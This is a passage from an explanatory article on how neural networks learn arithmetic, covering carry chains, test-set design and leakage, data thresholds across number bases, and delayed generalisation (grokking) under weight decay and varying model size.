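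When digits in the same column shared a position label, one-layer transformers trained on sums of up to 30 digits had a median accuracy above 95% on 200-digit sums. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit sums. Transformers with no position labels, or with ordinary ones that started from a random number, did not generalise well to longer sums. The shared labels mark which digits belong together, so the network has to learn only what to do with those digits.

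A follow-up by Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, extended the method to sums of many numbers. The networks trained on sums of up to ten numbers of up to ten digits, and reached a median accuracy of at least 90% on sums of up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. A second label showed which number each digit belonged to, and the networks learned to write out running totals, so that each step added only two numbers. Networks that wrote the same running totals but marked position in other ways failed completely on sums of 13 numbers of 13 digits.

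Wei (2026) reports in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* 100% accuracy on million-digit numbers after training on 16-digit numbers. Like the Neural GPU, Wei's network applies one local rule at every position. It repeats the rule until the result stops changing, and forces its internal values into discrete states so that small errors can't build up.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, trained a network to add using only 225 decimal sums with numbers of at most three digits. They found no errors up to 2,450 digits, the longest sums that fitted in their computer's memory. The network moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. It learned from complete records of every symbol and move made by a correct adding program, and it had as many internal dimensions as the program had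 states. It therefore had to imitate a procedure rather than find one from questions and answers alone.

These successes show that some neural networks can add numbers longer than those they trained on. But each method supplies part of the solution in advance, by lining up the columns, using the same rule everywhere or showing the intermediate steps. The results therefore don't show that a plain transformer would learn those parts from sums alone.

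### Long carries in random sums

Random sums, even of long numbers, rarely require a carry to travel far. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of the 100 possible combinations, so each column creates a carry with probability 0.45. A column passes on a carry from its right only if its own digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in 10 of the 100 combinations, a probability of 0.1. By contrast, in 45,678+54,322, the carry from 8+2 passes through four further columns, because each of them adds up to 9.

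Suppose a model adds ten-digit numbers correctly except when a carry passes through four or more further positions. Such a chain can start in any of the six rightmost columns, so the chance that a random sum contains one is about

6 × 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.00027

The model errs on about 3 problems in 10,000 and scores 99.97%. The same calculation works for other limits.

| The model fails when a carry passes through at least | Score on random ten-digit sums | Chance that 10,000 random sums reveal no error |
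|---|---|---|
| 2 further positions | 96.4% | practically zero |
| 3 further positions | 99.7% | practically zero |
| 4 further positions | 99.97% | 7% |
| 6 further positions | 99.9998% | 98% |

If the test used 1,000 random sums instead of the 10,000 on Papailiopoulos's leaderboard, the model that fails at four positions would have a 76% chance of making no errors.

Trained networks fail in this way. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* reports on decimal addition models trained with 1,121 different seeds. For each model, the researchers measured how many digits a carry had to travel before the model got more than half of such sums wrong. This limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the models. About 5.5% managed at least 33 digits, and the best reached 112. These failures barely showed in random tests, where the models scored above 99%.

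Adding long carries to the training data helped only with carries up to the length seen in training. The resulting models could usually handle a carry through 20 digits but not through 30. A network can therefore generalise to longer numbers without generalising to longer carries.

The problem persists in much longer sums. A random sum of two 200-digit numbers has only about a 0.9% chance of containing a carry that passes through four or more further positions. A network that failed on all such sums and no others would still score about 99%, well above the 95% that Cho and colleagues set as their standard for success. A 95% score on random sums therefore can't rule out this fault, though this doesn't show that their networks have it.

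A wrong answer shows that a network computes something other than addition. Wei goes further, arguing that because addition has no exceptions, any score below 100% proves that the network has not learned the rule at all. This is too strong, since the model that scores 99.97% correctly handles every carry of up to three further positions, and these make up nearly all the cases. A score of 100% on random sums would not prove that a network had learned the rule, either.

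### Stratified and adversarial test sets

One remedy is to stratify the test set, which means sorting the sums into groups and reporting a separate score for each. With 1,000 sums for each length of carry chain, the model in the example would score 0% on chains where the carry travels four or more further positions and 100% on shorter ones. Shintani uses three groups of three-digit sums: those with no carry into the hundreds, those with one, and those with a carry into the thousands. The average over such groups does not measure accuracy on typical sums, because the researcher decides how many sums of each kind to include.

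Tests on longer numbers also need a separate score for each length. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks on binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and summarises their accuracy over lengths of 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60 digits. An average of about 50% over these lengths could come from a network that gets every sum right up to 40 digits and none beyond that, or from one that gets half the sums right at every length.

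An adversarial test set consists of inputs chosen because they seem likely to cause errors. Neural GPUs that multiplied random 100-digit numbers almost perfectly could get 2×2 right but fail when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One such model failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single-digit numbers written this way. The pairs that failed varied with the random seed, so averaging several models could remove these errors, but not the errors on long carries, which all the models made.

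Adversarial tests cover only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. Papazov and colleagues tested their network on random numbers and on all 100 pairs of numbers that repeat a single digit, such as 333…3+777…7, which they had found to be the hardest cases. These pairs never contain a long carry chain, because every column creates its own carry if the two digits add up to 10 or more, and no carry starts if they add up to 9 or less. A sum like 999…9+000…1 would test a long chain, since a single carry passes through every column. Leaving out such sums matters less for their network than it would for a Neural GPU, because their network works through the columns one by one, and a carry enters a column in the same way however far it has come.

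Papazov and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two agents of their kind always behave identically, so they rely on tests to gain confidence. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers that calculate with a fixed number of bits agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. If one such transformer adds correctly at every length, a finite test could in principle prove that another does too, by comparing the two on every input up to that length. But that could be too many inputs to check, since there are already 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits.

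### Duplicates and swapped numbers

A test score can also be too high because of leakage, where information about the test answers reaches the network during training. In the simplest case, a test sum is also a training sum. If researchers draw 10,000 training sums at random, with repeats allowed, from the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, about 63% of independently drawn test sums will be among them. With the same number of training sums, the overlap is about 1% for numbers below 1,000 and practically zero for ten-digit numbers.

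Lee and colleagues avoided duplicates by drawing test sums from outside the training set. This doesn't work for one-digit sums, because their standard training set included all 100 of them. When they trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers and tested each length separately, every sum in the one-digit test had already appeared in training.

Test sums that appear in training with their numbers swapped are easier to overlook. In Maltoni and Ferrara's random split, this is true of about three quarters of the test sums, for example 41+70 when 70+41 is in training. A network that stored its training sums and ignored the order of the numbers would score about 75%. This can't explain the actual score of 100%, since roughly 1,050 of the 4,096 test sums appeared in training in neither order. The square block avoids the problem, because if it contains 41+70, it also contains 70+41.

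In other cases swapping matters much more. Tian and colleagues' network stopped generalising when they kept mirror pairs together. Shintani's digit-fact program scored 0% on a split that withheld certain pairs of digits from the units column, and 85% once it could also swap the two numbers. It could therefore pass most of that test without working out any new digit fact. On a split that withheld long carries, the program scored 0% with or without swapping.

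Whether swapping the numbers counts as leakage depends on what the test is for. A network that has learned that order doesn't matter in addition has generalised to some extent. But if the test is meant to show whether the network can work out a sum it has no stored answer for, both orders have to stay out of training.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Leakage can also occur after training. Researchers often save copies of a network's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and keep the one that performs best. If they choose it by its test score, the score they report will tend to be too high. Suppose each of 50 checkpoints would get 90% of all possible sums right, and each is tested on 1,000 sums. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 92% by luck. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is usually smaller.

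The usual solution is to divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a test set used only for the final score. Maltoni and Ferrara used the same sums for validation and testing because, they said, they had no settings to tune. Their network averaged 100% over five runs on the random split, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the result.

The choice of which trained network to report matters more when the test numbers are longer than those in training, because networks that do equally well on the trained lengths can differ greatly beyond them. Kaiser and Sutskever trained 729 versions of each network, with different settings and seeds, and reported the best. Usually only a few of the 729 Neural GPUs generalised to 2,000 bits, though a significant fraction worked well at 200 bits. Training can therefore produce a network that adds 2,000-bit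 numbers, but a single run would probably not have produced one.

Cho and colleagues report the median of eight runs, so their main result does not depend on one lucky seed. Within each run, however, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. They did not train the network on those sums, but they did use them to choose which version to test. Someone who had only sums of up to 30 digits could not have made the same choice and might have ended up with a worse network. In a stricter test, they would choose the checkpoint using only sums of the lengths seen in training, and use the 200-digit sums once, for the final score.

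## How much of the data a network must see

A network that fails on unseen sums may have trained on too few examples, or on the wrong ones. Researchers can check this by keeping the network and its training settings fixed while changing the format of the training sums, the mix of easy and hard cases, or the number of examples. Any of these changes can make the network succeed, although adding more examples sometimes makes a successful network fail.

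### Writing the units first

The leading digit of a sum can depend on every digit of the numbers being added. Lee and colleagues prove this with examples such as 999 + 000 = 999 and 999 + 010 = 1009. A procedure without access to the tens digit of the second number can't determine whether the answer starts with 9 or 1, and the same argument applies to each of the other digits.

If the network writes the units first, it needs only two digits and a carry at each step. The carry doesn't appear in the text, but the network can work it out. In 128+367, for example, the answer digit 5 is smaller than the 8 above it, so the column must have added up to ten or more. A few thousand sums cover nearly all of the 200 possible combinations of two digits and a carry many times, whereas the six digits of two three-digit numbers have a million combinations.

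With the units digit written first, Lee and colleagues' network could not add after training on 1,000 sums but added almost perfectly after training on 4,000, or 0.4% of the million possible pairs. With the digits in the usual order, its accuracy stalled near 85%.

But each reversed example also had a dollar sign at the start and end, while the ordinary examples had none. Adding dollar signs to the ordinary format raised its accuracy at 10,000 sums from 88.2% to 97.8%. Padding the numbers with zeros, as in 112+029=0141, had almost the same effect. The plateau near 85% is therefore poor evidence about the order of the digits, since adding dollar signs removes most of the shortfall. Reversing the answers still helped when both formats had dollar signs, mainly by reducing the number of sums the network needed.

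Showing the working further reduced the number of training examples needed. When each example listed the digit sums and carries, 2,000 were enough for 100% accuracy. With a longer explanation of every step, 1,000 were enough. However, the longer explanation needs the most text overall. It takes 281 tokens per example, compared with 64 for the short version and 15 for a reversed sum, so 1,000 fully explained sums contain 281,000 tokens, while 4,000 reversed sums contain 60,000.

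### Balancing the training sums

Some kinds of sum are rare in a random sample. If both numbers are random between 0 and 999, only one pair in 10,000 has two one-digit numbers, and about one in 100 has two numbers of at most two digits each. About 17% of the sums have no carry, 14% have a carry in all three columns, and the other 70% have one or two carries.

Lee and colleagues corrected for this in their standard training set of 10,000 sums. It contains all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with 2,500 examples for each number of carries from none to three. They used numbers padded with zeros to compare sampling methods.

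| Training sums | All test sums | Two-digit sums | No carry | One carry | Two carries | Three carries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.7% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 95.0% |
| Balanced lengths | 98.1% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 95.9% |
| Balanced carries | 98.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 99.0% | 98.2% |

When trained on randomly sampled sums, the network was least accurate on those with no carries and those with three, which were also the rarest in training. Balancing the training set by number of carries raised accuracy on both groups above 98%, but accuracy on sums with one carry fell by one percentage point.

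Whether balancing seems worthwhile depends on the test as much as on the training data. The overall gain was only about half a percentage point because the random test sums included few of the cases that balancing helps. On a test made up entirely of sums with three carries, the same change would cut the error rate from 5.0% to 1.8%.

### One Collatz step in two number bases

Changing the number base also changes the format without changing the problem. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The network reads the digits of n in some base and writes the digits of the result in the same base.

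Halving is about equally simple in every even base, since each digit of the answer depends on only two neighbouring digits of the input. The difficulty of 3n + 1 varies more from base to base. The calculation runs from right to left. Each digit d receives a carry of 0, 1 or 2, and 3d plus the carry gives the digit to write and the carry to pass on. The "+ 1" acts as a carry of 1 into the rightmost column.

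For example, 173 is 445 in base 6 and 255 in base 8:

| Column, from the right | Base 6: 3 × digit + carry | Write | Pass on | Base 8: 3 × digit + carry | Write | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 | 4 | 2 | 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 | 2 | 2 | 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 + 2 = 14 | 2 | 2 | 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | – |

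The answers are 2224 in base 6 and 1010 in base 8, both of which equal 520.

When a number is tripled in base 6, the incoming carry never affects the outgoing one. A 4 gives 12, 13 or 14, depending on the incoming carry, and all three contain two sixes. This holds for every digit d, because 3d is a multiple of 3, and adding at most 2 never reaches the next multiple of 6. In base 8, a 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, so the outgoing carry is 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2 otherwise. The outgoing carry from a 2 also depends on the incoming one. A run of 5s and 2s can therefore transmit a change in the rightmost digit all the way to the front.

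In base 8, 169 and 171 are written as 251 and 253, and their answers, 774 and 1002, differ in every column. In base 6, they are written as 441 and 443, and their answers, 2204 and 2214, differ in one digit.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez summarises this property of a base with a number called the carry measure. For each incoming carry, we work out how often a random digit produces an outgoing carry of 0, 1 or 2. We then compare each pair of these distributions by finding the share of probability we would have to move to turn one into the other. The carry measure is the largest of these shares. In base 8 with an incoming carry of 0, three of the eight digits produce a carry of 0, three produce 1 and two produce 2. With an incoming carry of 1, the counts are three, two and three. Moving one eighth of the probability turns the first distribution into the second, and no other pair differs by more, so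 the carry measure is 1/8. It is 0 in any base b divisible by 3, and 1/b in the other bases tested.

### Data thresholds in six bases

Gomezjurado Gonzalez measured the data threshold by training the same network on sets of different sizes, drawn from the numbers between 1 and 200,000. A set was large enough if the network reached 90% exact-match accuracy within 30,000 steps. The thresholds are interpolations between the sizes tested.

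| Base | Threshold (average of two seeds, rounded) | Digits needed to write 200,000 | Carry measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,330 | 18 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 410 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 6,230 | 6 | 1/8 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 5,460 | 5 | 1/16 |
| 24 | 2,030 | 4 | 0 |

The network needed about 410 integers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8, a fifteenfold difference for the same function on the same range of numbers. In both bases it fitted its training data within 1,500 steps at every size, so a failure to fit does not explain the low scores. With enough data, it reached nearly full accuracy in all six bases.

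With only six bases, it would be easy to look at the results and then find some property that happens to put the bases in the right order. Gomezjurado Gonzalez reduced this risk by writing down three comparisons before training: base 6 against base 8, base 6 against base 16, and base 12 against base 16. These comparisons separate the carry measure from the rival explanation, input length. If shorter inputs were easier, base 6 should have needed more data than bases 8 and 16, which have shorter inputs, and base 12 should have needed the same amount as base 16, which has inputs of the same length. Instead, the base with a carry measure of zero needed far less data in all three comparisons, by margins much larger than the differences between seeds.

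To test whether these results reflected some other advantage of bases divisible by 3, a second experiment, also with planned comparisons, replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, which has a carry measure of zero in bases divisible by 5. The thresholds for bases 10 and 20 were about 470 and 2,000 integers. Base 6, the easiest base for 3n + 1, needed about 10,000, close to the 10,800 for base 8. The advantage therefore depends on the relation between the base and the multiplier.

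The carry measure is zero for bases 6, 12 and 24, yet base 24 needed five times as much data as base 6, so the measure doesn't explain all the differences between bases. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that the thresholds of these three bases rise with the number of digit symbols. A link is plausible because a base with more symbols has more local patterns to learn. Base 6 has 36 pairs of neighbouring digits, and base 24 has 576. But the link was not a planned prediction, so testing it requires a new experiment.

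The errors just below the threshold also suggest that carries cause the difficulty. In bases 2, 8 and 16, the networks were nearly perfect on even numbers and much worse on odd ones. In base 8, training on 4,000 integers gave an overall accuracy of about 79%, so if nearly all the even numbers were right, only about 58% of the odd ones were. In bases 8 and 16, accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of digits that transmit carries grew. This analysis was exploratory too, but it fits the planned result well, since long carry chains should be hard according to the carry measure.

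A data threshold also depends on how long training lasts. In earlier base-8 runs with numbers up to 10,000, a network trained on 2,000 integers had 69% accuracy after 10,000 steps and 93% after 40,000. With a limit of 10,000 steps, 2,000 integers would have looked like too few.

Another experiment shows how much a network can get out of a small dataset. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took a base-8 network that had trained for 500,000 steps on 1,000 integers and kept its encoder, the half that reads the input. A new decoder, the half that writes the answer, then trained on the same 1,000 integers with the encoder frozen. It reached 95% accuracy in 2,000 steps, while a complete network trained from scratch had 31% at that point and 37% after 18,000 steps. With a frozen random encoder, the new decoder reached only 27%. So the 1,000 integers contained enough information to generalise well, but extracting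 it took much longer than the 30,000 steps allowed in the threshold experiments. (All these runs used one learning rate, and the random encoder might do better with another.)

### When more data slow learning down

Beyond the threshold, one might expect extra examples to make learning faster, or at least no slower. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* reports a task where this is false. The task comes from sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare strands of DNA. The network receives two strings of five letters and has to produce a six-by-six table of scores. Each inner cell is the largest of three numbers:

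- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the cell above, minus 5
- the cell to the left, minus 5

The first row and column are fixed at 0, −5, −10 and so on. If both strings begin with A, the first inner cell is the largest of 0 + 5, −5 − 5 and −5 − 5, which is 5. An answer counts as correct only if the entire table is right.

The researchers trained on between 200 and 100,000 examples and counted how many updates the network needed to get 98% of unseen tables right. It needed the fewest with a training set of intermediate size and more with the largest sets. The pattern appeared with networks of different depths and with several batch sizes. The averages leave out runs that never reached 98%, so they show how fast successful runs were, not how likely a run was to succeed.

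For direct multiplication of three-digit numbers, learning sped up as the dataset grew, and then its speed levelled off rather than falling. Ten-digit addition also had no intermediate dataset size at which learning was fastest. But arithmetic doesn't always differ from alignment in this way, because learning multiplication did slow down at larger dataset sizes when the network had to write out the partial products.

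Networks trained on larger sets need more updates, each of which uses 160 examples, but fewer passes through the data. In 50,000 updates, a network goes through a set of 5,000 examples 1,600 times but through a set of 100,000 only 80 times. The result is therefore about the amount of training computation, and doesn't imply that large datasets lead to worse networks in the end.

The researchers attached four random bits to each table to see how much of the training progress came from memorisation, since the network could learn these bits only by storing them. With small datasets, the network learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace and got almost no unseen tables right, as we would expect if it was memorising both. With larger datasets, it learned the tables first, even though each table has 36 entries and only four random bits. Early in training, the gap between its accuracy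 on the training tables and on the random bits was close to its accuracy on unseen tables. This suggests a partly learned rule was already helping the network fit its training data. The agreement is only approximate and disappears later in training, so we can't use it to divide the training examples into memorised and computed ones.

Storing the random bits also took more updates as the dataset grew. The researchers suggest that these extra updates contribute to the slowdown, along with the loss of useful chance correlations in the data. They tested the idea of useful chance correlations on Rule 90, which updates a row of black and white cells. Each cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Over all possible rows, knowing one neighbour does not help predict the result. In a small sample, however, black left neighbours may happen to go with black results slightly more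 often than not, which gives the network an easy first step. Such correlations shrink as the sample grows. A proportion that should be 50% is typically off by about five percentage points in 100 examples, but by only half a point in 10,000.

Two experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers deliberately created such easy patterns by training on rows with far more cells of one colour than the other. The network learned Rule 90 faster at large dataset sizes, even though the test rows were still unbiased. In the second, they constructed sets of 2,000 rows with no single-neighbour patterns in the first update, and the network took longer on average to fit them. Both changes also altered other properties of the rows. Nobody has measured these accidental patterns in the alignment task, where the slowdown first appeared, so the explanation for that task remains a hypothesis.

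### Repeating a smaller set

A network can learn a task from a smaller dataset but fail to learn it from a larger one. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the remainder after division by 67. Every network trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but some saw a smaller set many times and others saw nearly every example only once.

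| Distinct examples | Average number of repeats | Average accuracy | Networks that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| New ones throughout | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

An accuracy of 3% is what a network gets by always answering 0. Testing only the first row or only the last two would suggest that this network can't learn the task in 600 million examples, though the reasons for failure are opposite in the two cases. The averages in the middle rows are misleading because most networks did not end up near them. With 50 million distinct examples, 22 of the 25 networks got at least half of the answers right, but only seven learned the whole task.

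More training helped the networks with 100 million distinct examples. After 2 billion training examples, counting repeats, 5 of these 19 networks had learned the task, while none of the networks that always received new examples had. On a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, networks with 25 million distinct examples learned an average of 62 of the first 100 divisors, compared with 27 for networks that always received new examples.

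A network can benefit from repetition even when most of its training examples are new. Charton and Kempe also drew a quarter of the training examples from a small fixed set and made the rest new. With a fixed set of 2.5 million examples, 58% of the networks learned the multiplication task, compared with none when all examples were new. They chose the repeated examples at random, and hand-picking them on the divisor task brought little or no improvement, so the benefit seems to come from the repetition rather than from anything special about those examples.

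In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation from the one tested on Rule 90. In one of their tasks, a network receives 20 bits and must determine whether a particular six of them contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which six. A network trained on 16,384 of the roughly one million possible inputs learned the task in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all of them needed more than 2,000. Since each step used the network's whole training set, training on the smaller set took about a hundred times less computation.

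They attribute the difference to the balance between layers. The output layer starts with small parameters, so the first layer, which has to find the six relevant bits, receives only weak corrections. Chance irregularities in a small dataset make the output layer's parameters grow sooner, and the first layer then learns faster. Training first on the small set with random labels gave a similar speed-up, so the benefit did not depend on information about the rule. Choosing better starting sizes for the parameters in each layer removed the difference between the small and full datasets.

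These results limit how far the explanation from Rule 90 applies. Liu and colleagues removed the simplest accidental patterns from their small datasets, including any link between a single bit and the answer, and the speed-up remained. So a network can benefit from a small dataset even when no single input bit gives it an easy place to start. They don't expect the effect in every task, and note that ordinary linear regression shows no sign of it. In a test of whether a network can learn arithmetic, a failure with plenty of data may come from the starting values of the parameters, which have nothing to do with arithmetic.

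### The same 4,000 sums

Networks trained on similar amounts of data can perform very differently depending on the set-up. Lee and colleagues' network learned to add almost perfectly from about 4,000 sums. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers on 4,000 sums, 0.4% of the million pairs of three-digit numbers, and tested them on the rest. The ordinary transformer got 1% of the unseen sums completely right and 39% of the individual digits right.

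Ma and colleagues then added a mask to the network's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position draws on the others. The mask initially favours connections between digits in matching columns, and training can adjust it. Average accuracy on whole sums rose substantially, to 60%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points over five seeds. However, the mask supplies part of the solution, because the network no longer has to learn which digits belong together. Ma and colleagues call this an oracle assumption, because for many tasks nobody knows the right mask.

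Several differences could explain why 4,000 sums were enough in one experiment and not in the other. Lee and colleagues' network wrote the units first and could use each digit it had written to work out the next carry, while Ma and colleagues' network had to produce all the digits at once. Lee and colleagues also trained their network for much longer. They made 5,000 updates, each on 256 stretches of text long enough to hold about 16 sums, so the network went through a set of 4,000 sums about 5,000 times. Ma and colleagues made 50 passes through the data, or about 800 updates. The ordinary transformer's score of 1% may therefore be partly due to too little training.

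Another small transformer did learn addition from 0.4% of the table, so that score alone doesn't show that small transformers can't. A failure at one dataset size, in one format and with one way of choosing the examples applies only to that combination. To show that the amount of data is the problem, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest fixed, and to show that the network itself is the problem, they also have to try other formats, other samples and longer training.

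## How model size and training time change the outcome

A network that gets all its training sums right but most unseen sums wrong may still generalise if training continues. A network that is too small can't fit its training data, and a larger one may fit the data before it learns the rule. The clearest experiments on training time and size use modular arithmetic. For ordinary addition, Papailiopoulos's leaderboard shows how small a trained network can be.

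### Generalising long after fitting the training data

In 2022, Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. Dividing a by b means finding the number that, when multiplied by b, gives a result with the same remainder as a after division by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. They used half of the 9,312 possible equations for training, and the network got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising in the first 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all the unseen equations right. They named this delayed generalisation grokking. With less training data, the delay grew rapidly.

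In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found a shorter delay on addition modulo 97. They trained a multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler type of network with no attention, on 1,882 of the 9,409 sums. One run reached 100% accuracy on its training sums at step 1,000 and 99% on the unseen sums at step 33,000. Someone who stopped this run early could wrongly conclude that the network had only memorised its training sums and would not generalise.

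| Training stops | Training sums | Unseen sums | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1,000 | not yet fitted | low | The network can't learn even its training sums |
| At step 5,000 | 100% | about 20% | The network memorises |
| At step 40,000 | 100% | over 99% | The network generalises |

Guessing among 97 answers would score only about 1%, well below the 20% that Manir and Rupa describe as near chance. The order of the numbers explains the 20% better. Their network starts by adding the vectors for the two numbers, so it always gives 41+70 the same answer as 70+41. About a fifth of the unseen sums had appeared in training the other way round, so a network that had only memorised its training sums would score about 20%. The verdict at step 5,000 was therefore fair for the network at that point, but it was a poor guide to what the network would do later.

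The length of the delay also depends on chance. In five runs that differed only in their random seed, four reached 99% accuracy on unseen sums, after 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 steps, and the fifth had not reached it by step 400,000. If training had stopped at 25,000 steps, only one run would have counted as generalising, compared with three at 50,000 steps and four at 400,000. All five runs had fitted their training sums by step 2,000, so training accuracy could not be used to predict which would take longest.

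### Weight decay and the cost of memorising

In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that two circuits form in the network, each a part of the network that works out answers in a particular way. One circuit stores the training answers and the other computes the rule. The memorising circuit forms faster, so the network fits its training data before it generalises. But the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning that it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters.

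This difference matters because weight decay shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Once the network gets its training examples right, the loss has little further to fall, so weight decay has a larger relative effect. The network can keep its loss low with smaller parameters if more of each answer comes from the generalising circuit. Training therefore gradually strengthens that circuit and weakens the memorising one, and accuracy on unseen examples rises.

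The same argument explains why the amount of data matters. The memorising circuit needs larger weights with each additional example, but a rule needs the same weights for 5,000 examples as for 500. Below some critical number of examples, memorising needs smaller weights than the rule does, and the network should not generalise however long it trains. Varma and colleagues tested this by taking networks that had already generalised and training them further on smaller datasets. Accuracy on unseen examples fell sharply, as they had predicted.

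Manir and Rupa measured how the delay changes with the strength of weight decay. They trained a four-layer perceptron for up to 400,000 steps, with three seeds at each strength.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average delay after fitting the training sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | longer than the experiment |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 steps |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 steps |
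| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 steps |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 steps |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | did not fit the training sums |
| 0.005 | 0 of 3 | did not fit the training sums |

Increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the delay from 220,000 steps to 25,000. Doubling it to 0.002 prevented the network from learning even its training sums. The failed runs at the top of the table might have succeeded with more training, since the one success at 0.00005 came just before the experiment ended. For transformers, the average delay was shortest at the strongest weight decay Manir and Rupa tried, so their tests did not reach an upper limit.

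A failure to fit the training data can easily be mistaken for memorisation. In another experiment, all five runs of a narrower four-layer perceptron failed to generalise, while a two-layer one usually succeeded. Manir and Rupa report no step at which any of the five runs fitted the training sums, so these runs had not memorised them, although the paper first suggests that the deeper network was stuck in a memorising solution. When they used a wider four-layer network with weaker weight decay and a higher learning rate, all five runs generalised, so the number of layers did not prevent generalisation.

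In five networks of the same width, the typical parameter size was between 0.016 and 0.025 when they generalised, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This fits the idea that generalisation begins once the parameters have shrunk far enough. But each network was trained only once, and the parameters had nearly stopped shrinking by the time the networks generalised, so the similar values may partly reflect where the shrinking levels off.

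Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Song and Ye found that all five seeds generalised late for at least two of six prime moduli without weight decay, though these runs did use dropout. They also cite work by Thilak and colleagues, who linked late generalisation to cycles of instability in training, again without explicit weight decay. In another experiment they cite, Pearce and colleagues gave a network numbers already arranged in a circle, and it generalised without delay. This suggests that much of the delay is the time the network takes to learn a useful arrangement of the numbers.

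### Time to memorise and time to generalise

If training can produce either a stored list or a rule, the size of the network may affect which comes first. Song and Ye tested this on division modulo a prime number p, with half of the equations in training. They used ten primes from 97 to 139 and two-layer transformers with between about 17,000 and 32 million parameters. For each prime and size, they planned ten runs with different seeds and measured three things:

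1. *Time to memorise.* They replaced the equations with the same number of random examples with random labels, as in their capacity measurements. They counted the passes through the data until the network got 99% of the labels right. These measurements covered sizes up to about two million parameters.
2. *Time to generalise.* They trained the network on real division and counted the passes until it got 99% of the unseen equations right.
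3. *Delay.* In the division runs, they counted the passes between 99% accuracy on the training equations and 98% on the unseen ones. If the network reached the target for unseen equations first, the delay was zero.

Song and Ye hypothesised that generalisation is delayed at sizes where networks memorise faster than they generalise. The results fall into three regimes. The smallest networks underfit, staying inaccurate on both training and unseen equations. Somewhat larger networks generalise without delay. Still larger networks memorise faster than they generalise, and fit the training equations first. Song and Ye call this last regime grokking if all ten seeds show a delay.

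The regimes arise because the two times respond differently to size. Let f be the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that the random labels would fill. The measured time to memorise was roughly

12 × e^(11.1 f) passes.

A network with twice the capacity the labels need (f = 0.5) takes about 3,100 passes to memorise them. With four times the necessary capacity it takes about 190, and with ten times, about 37. The time to memorise falls steeply at first and then levels off, while the time to generalise falls more steadily, roughly halving each time the number of parameters doubles. Small networks generalise faster than they memorise because memorising takes them so long.

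This helps explain why some networks with room for all the training answers still generalise first. For p = 107, the 5,671 training answers take about 38,000 bits to store. A network with 137,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of about 107,000 bits, nearly three times as much. Yet at least one of its ten runs generalised without a delay. With 145,000 parameters, all ten runs had a delay.

The shortest of those ten delays was a single pass through the data, or 12 training steps. Power and colleagues' network took nearly a million steps to generalise after fitting its data in under a thousand. Both results count as grokking, but a researcher could easily miss a 12-step delay or end an experiment before a million-step delay was over.

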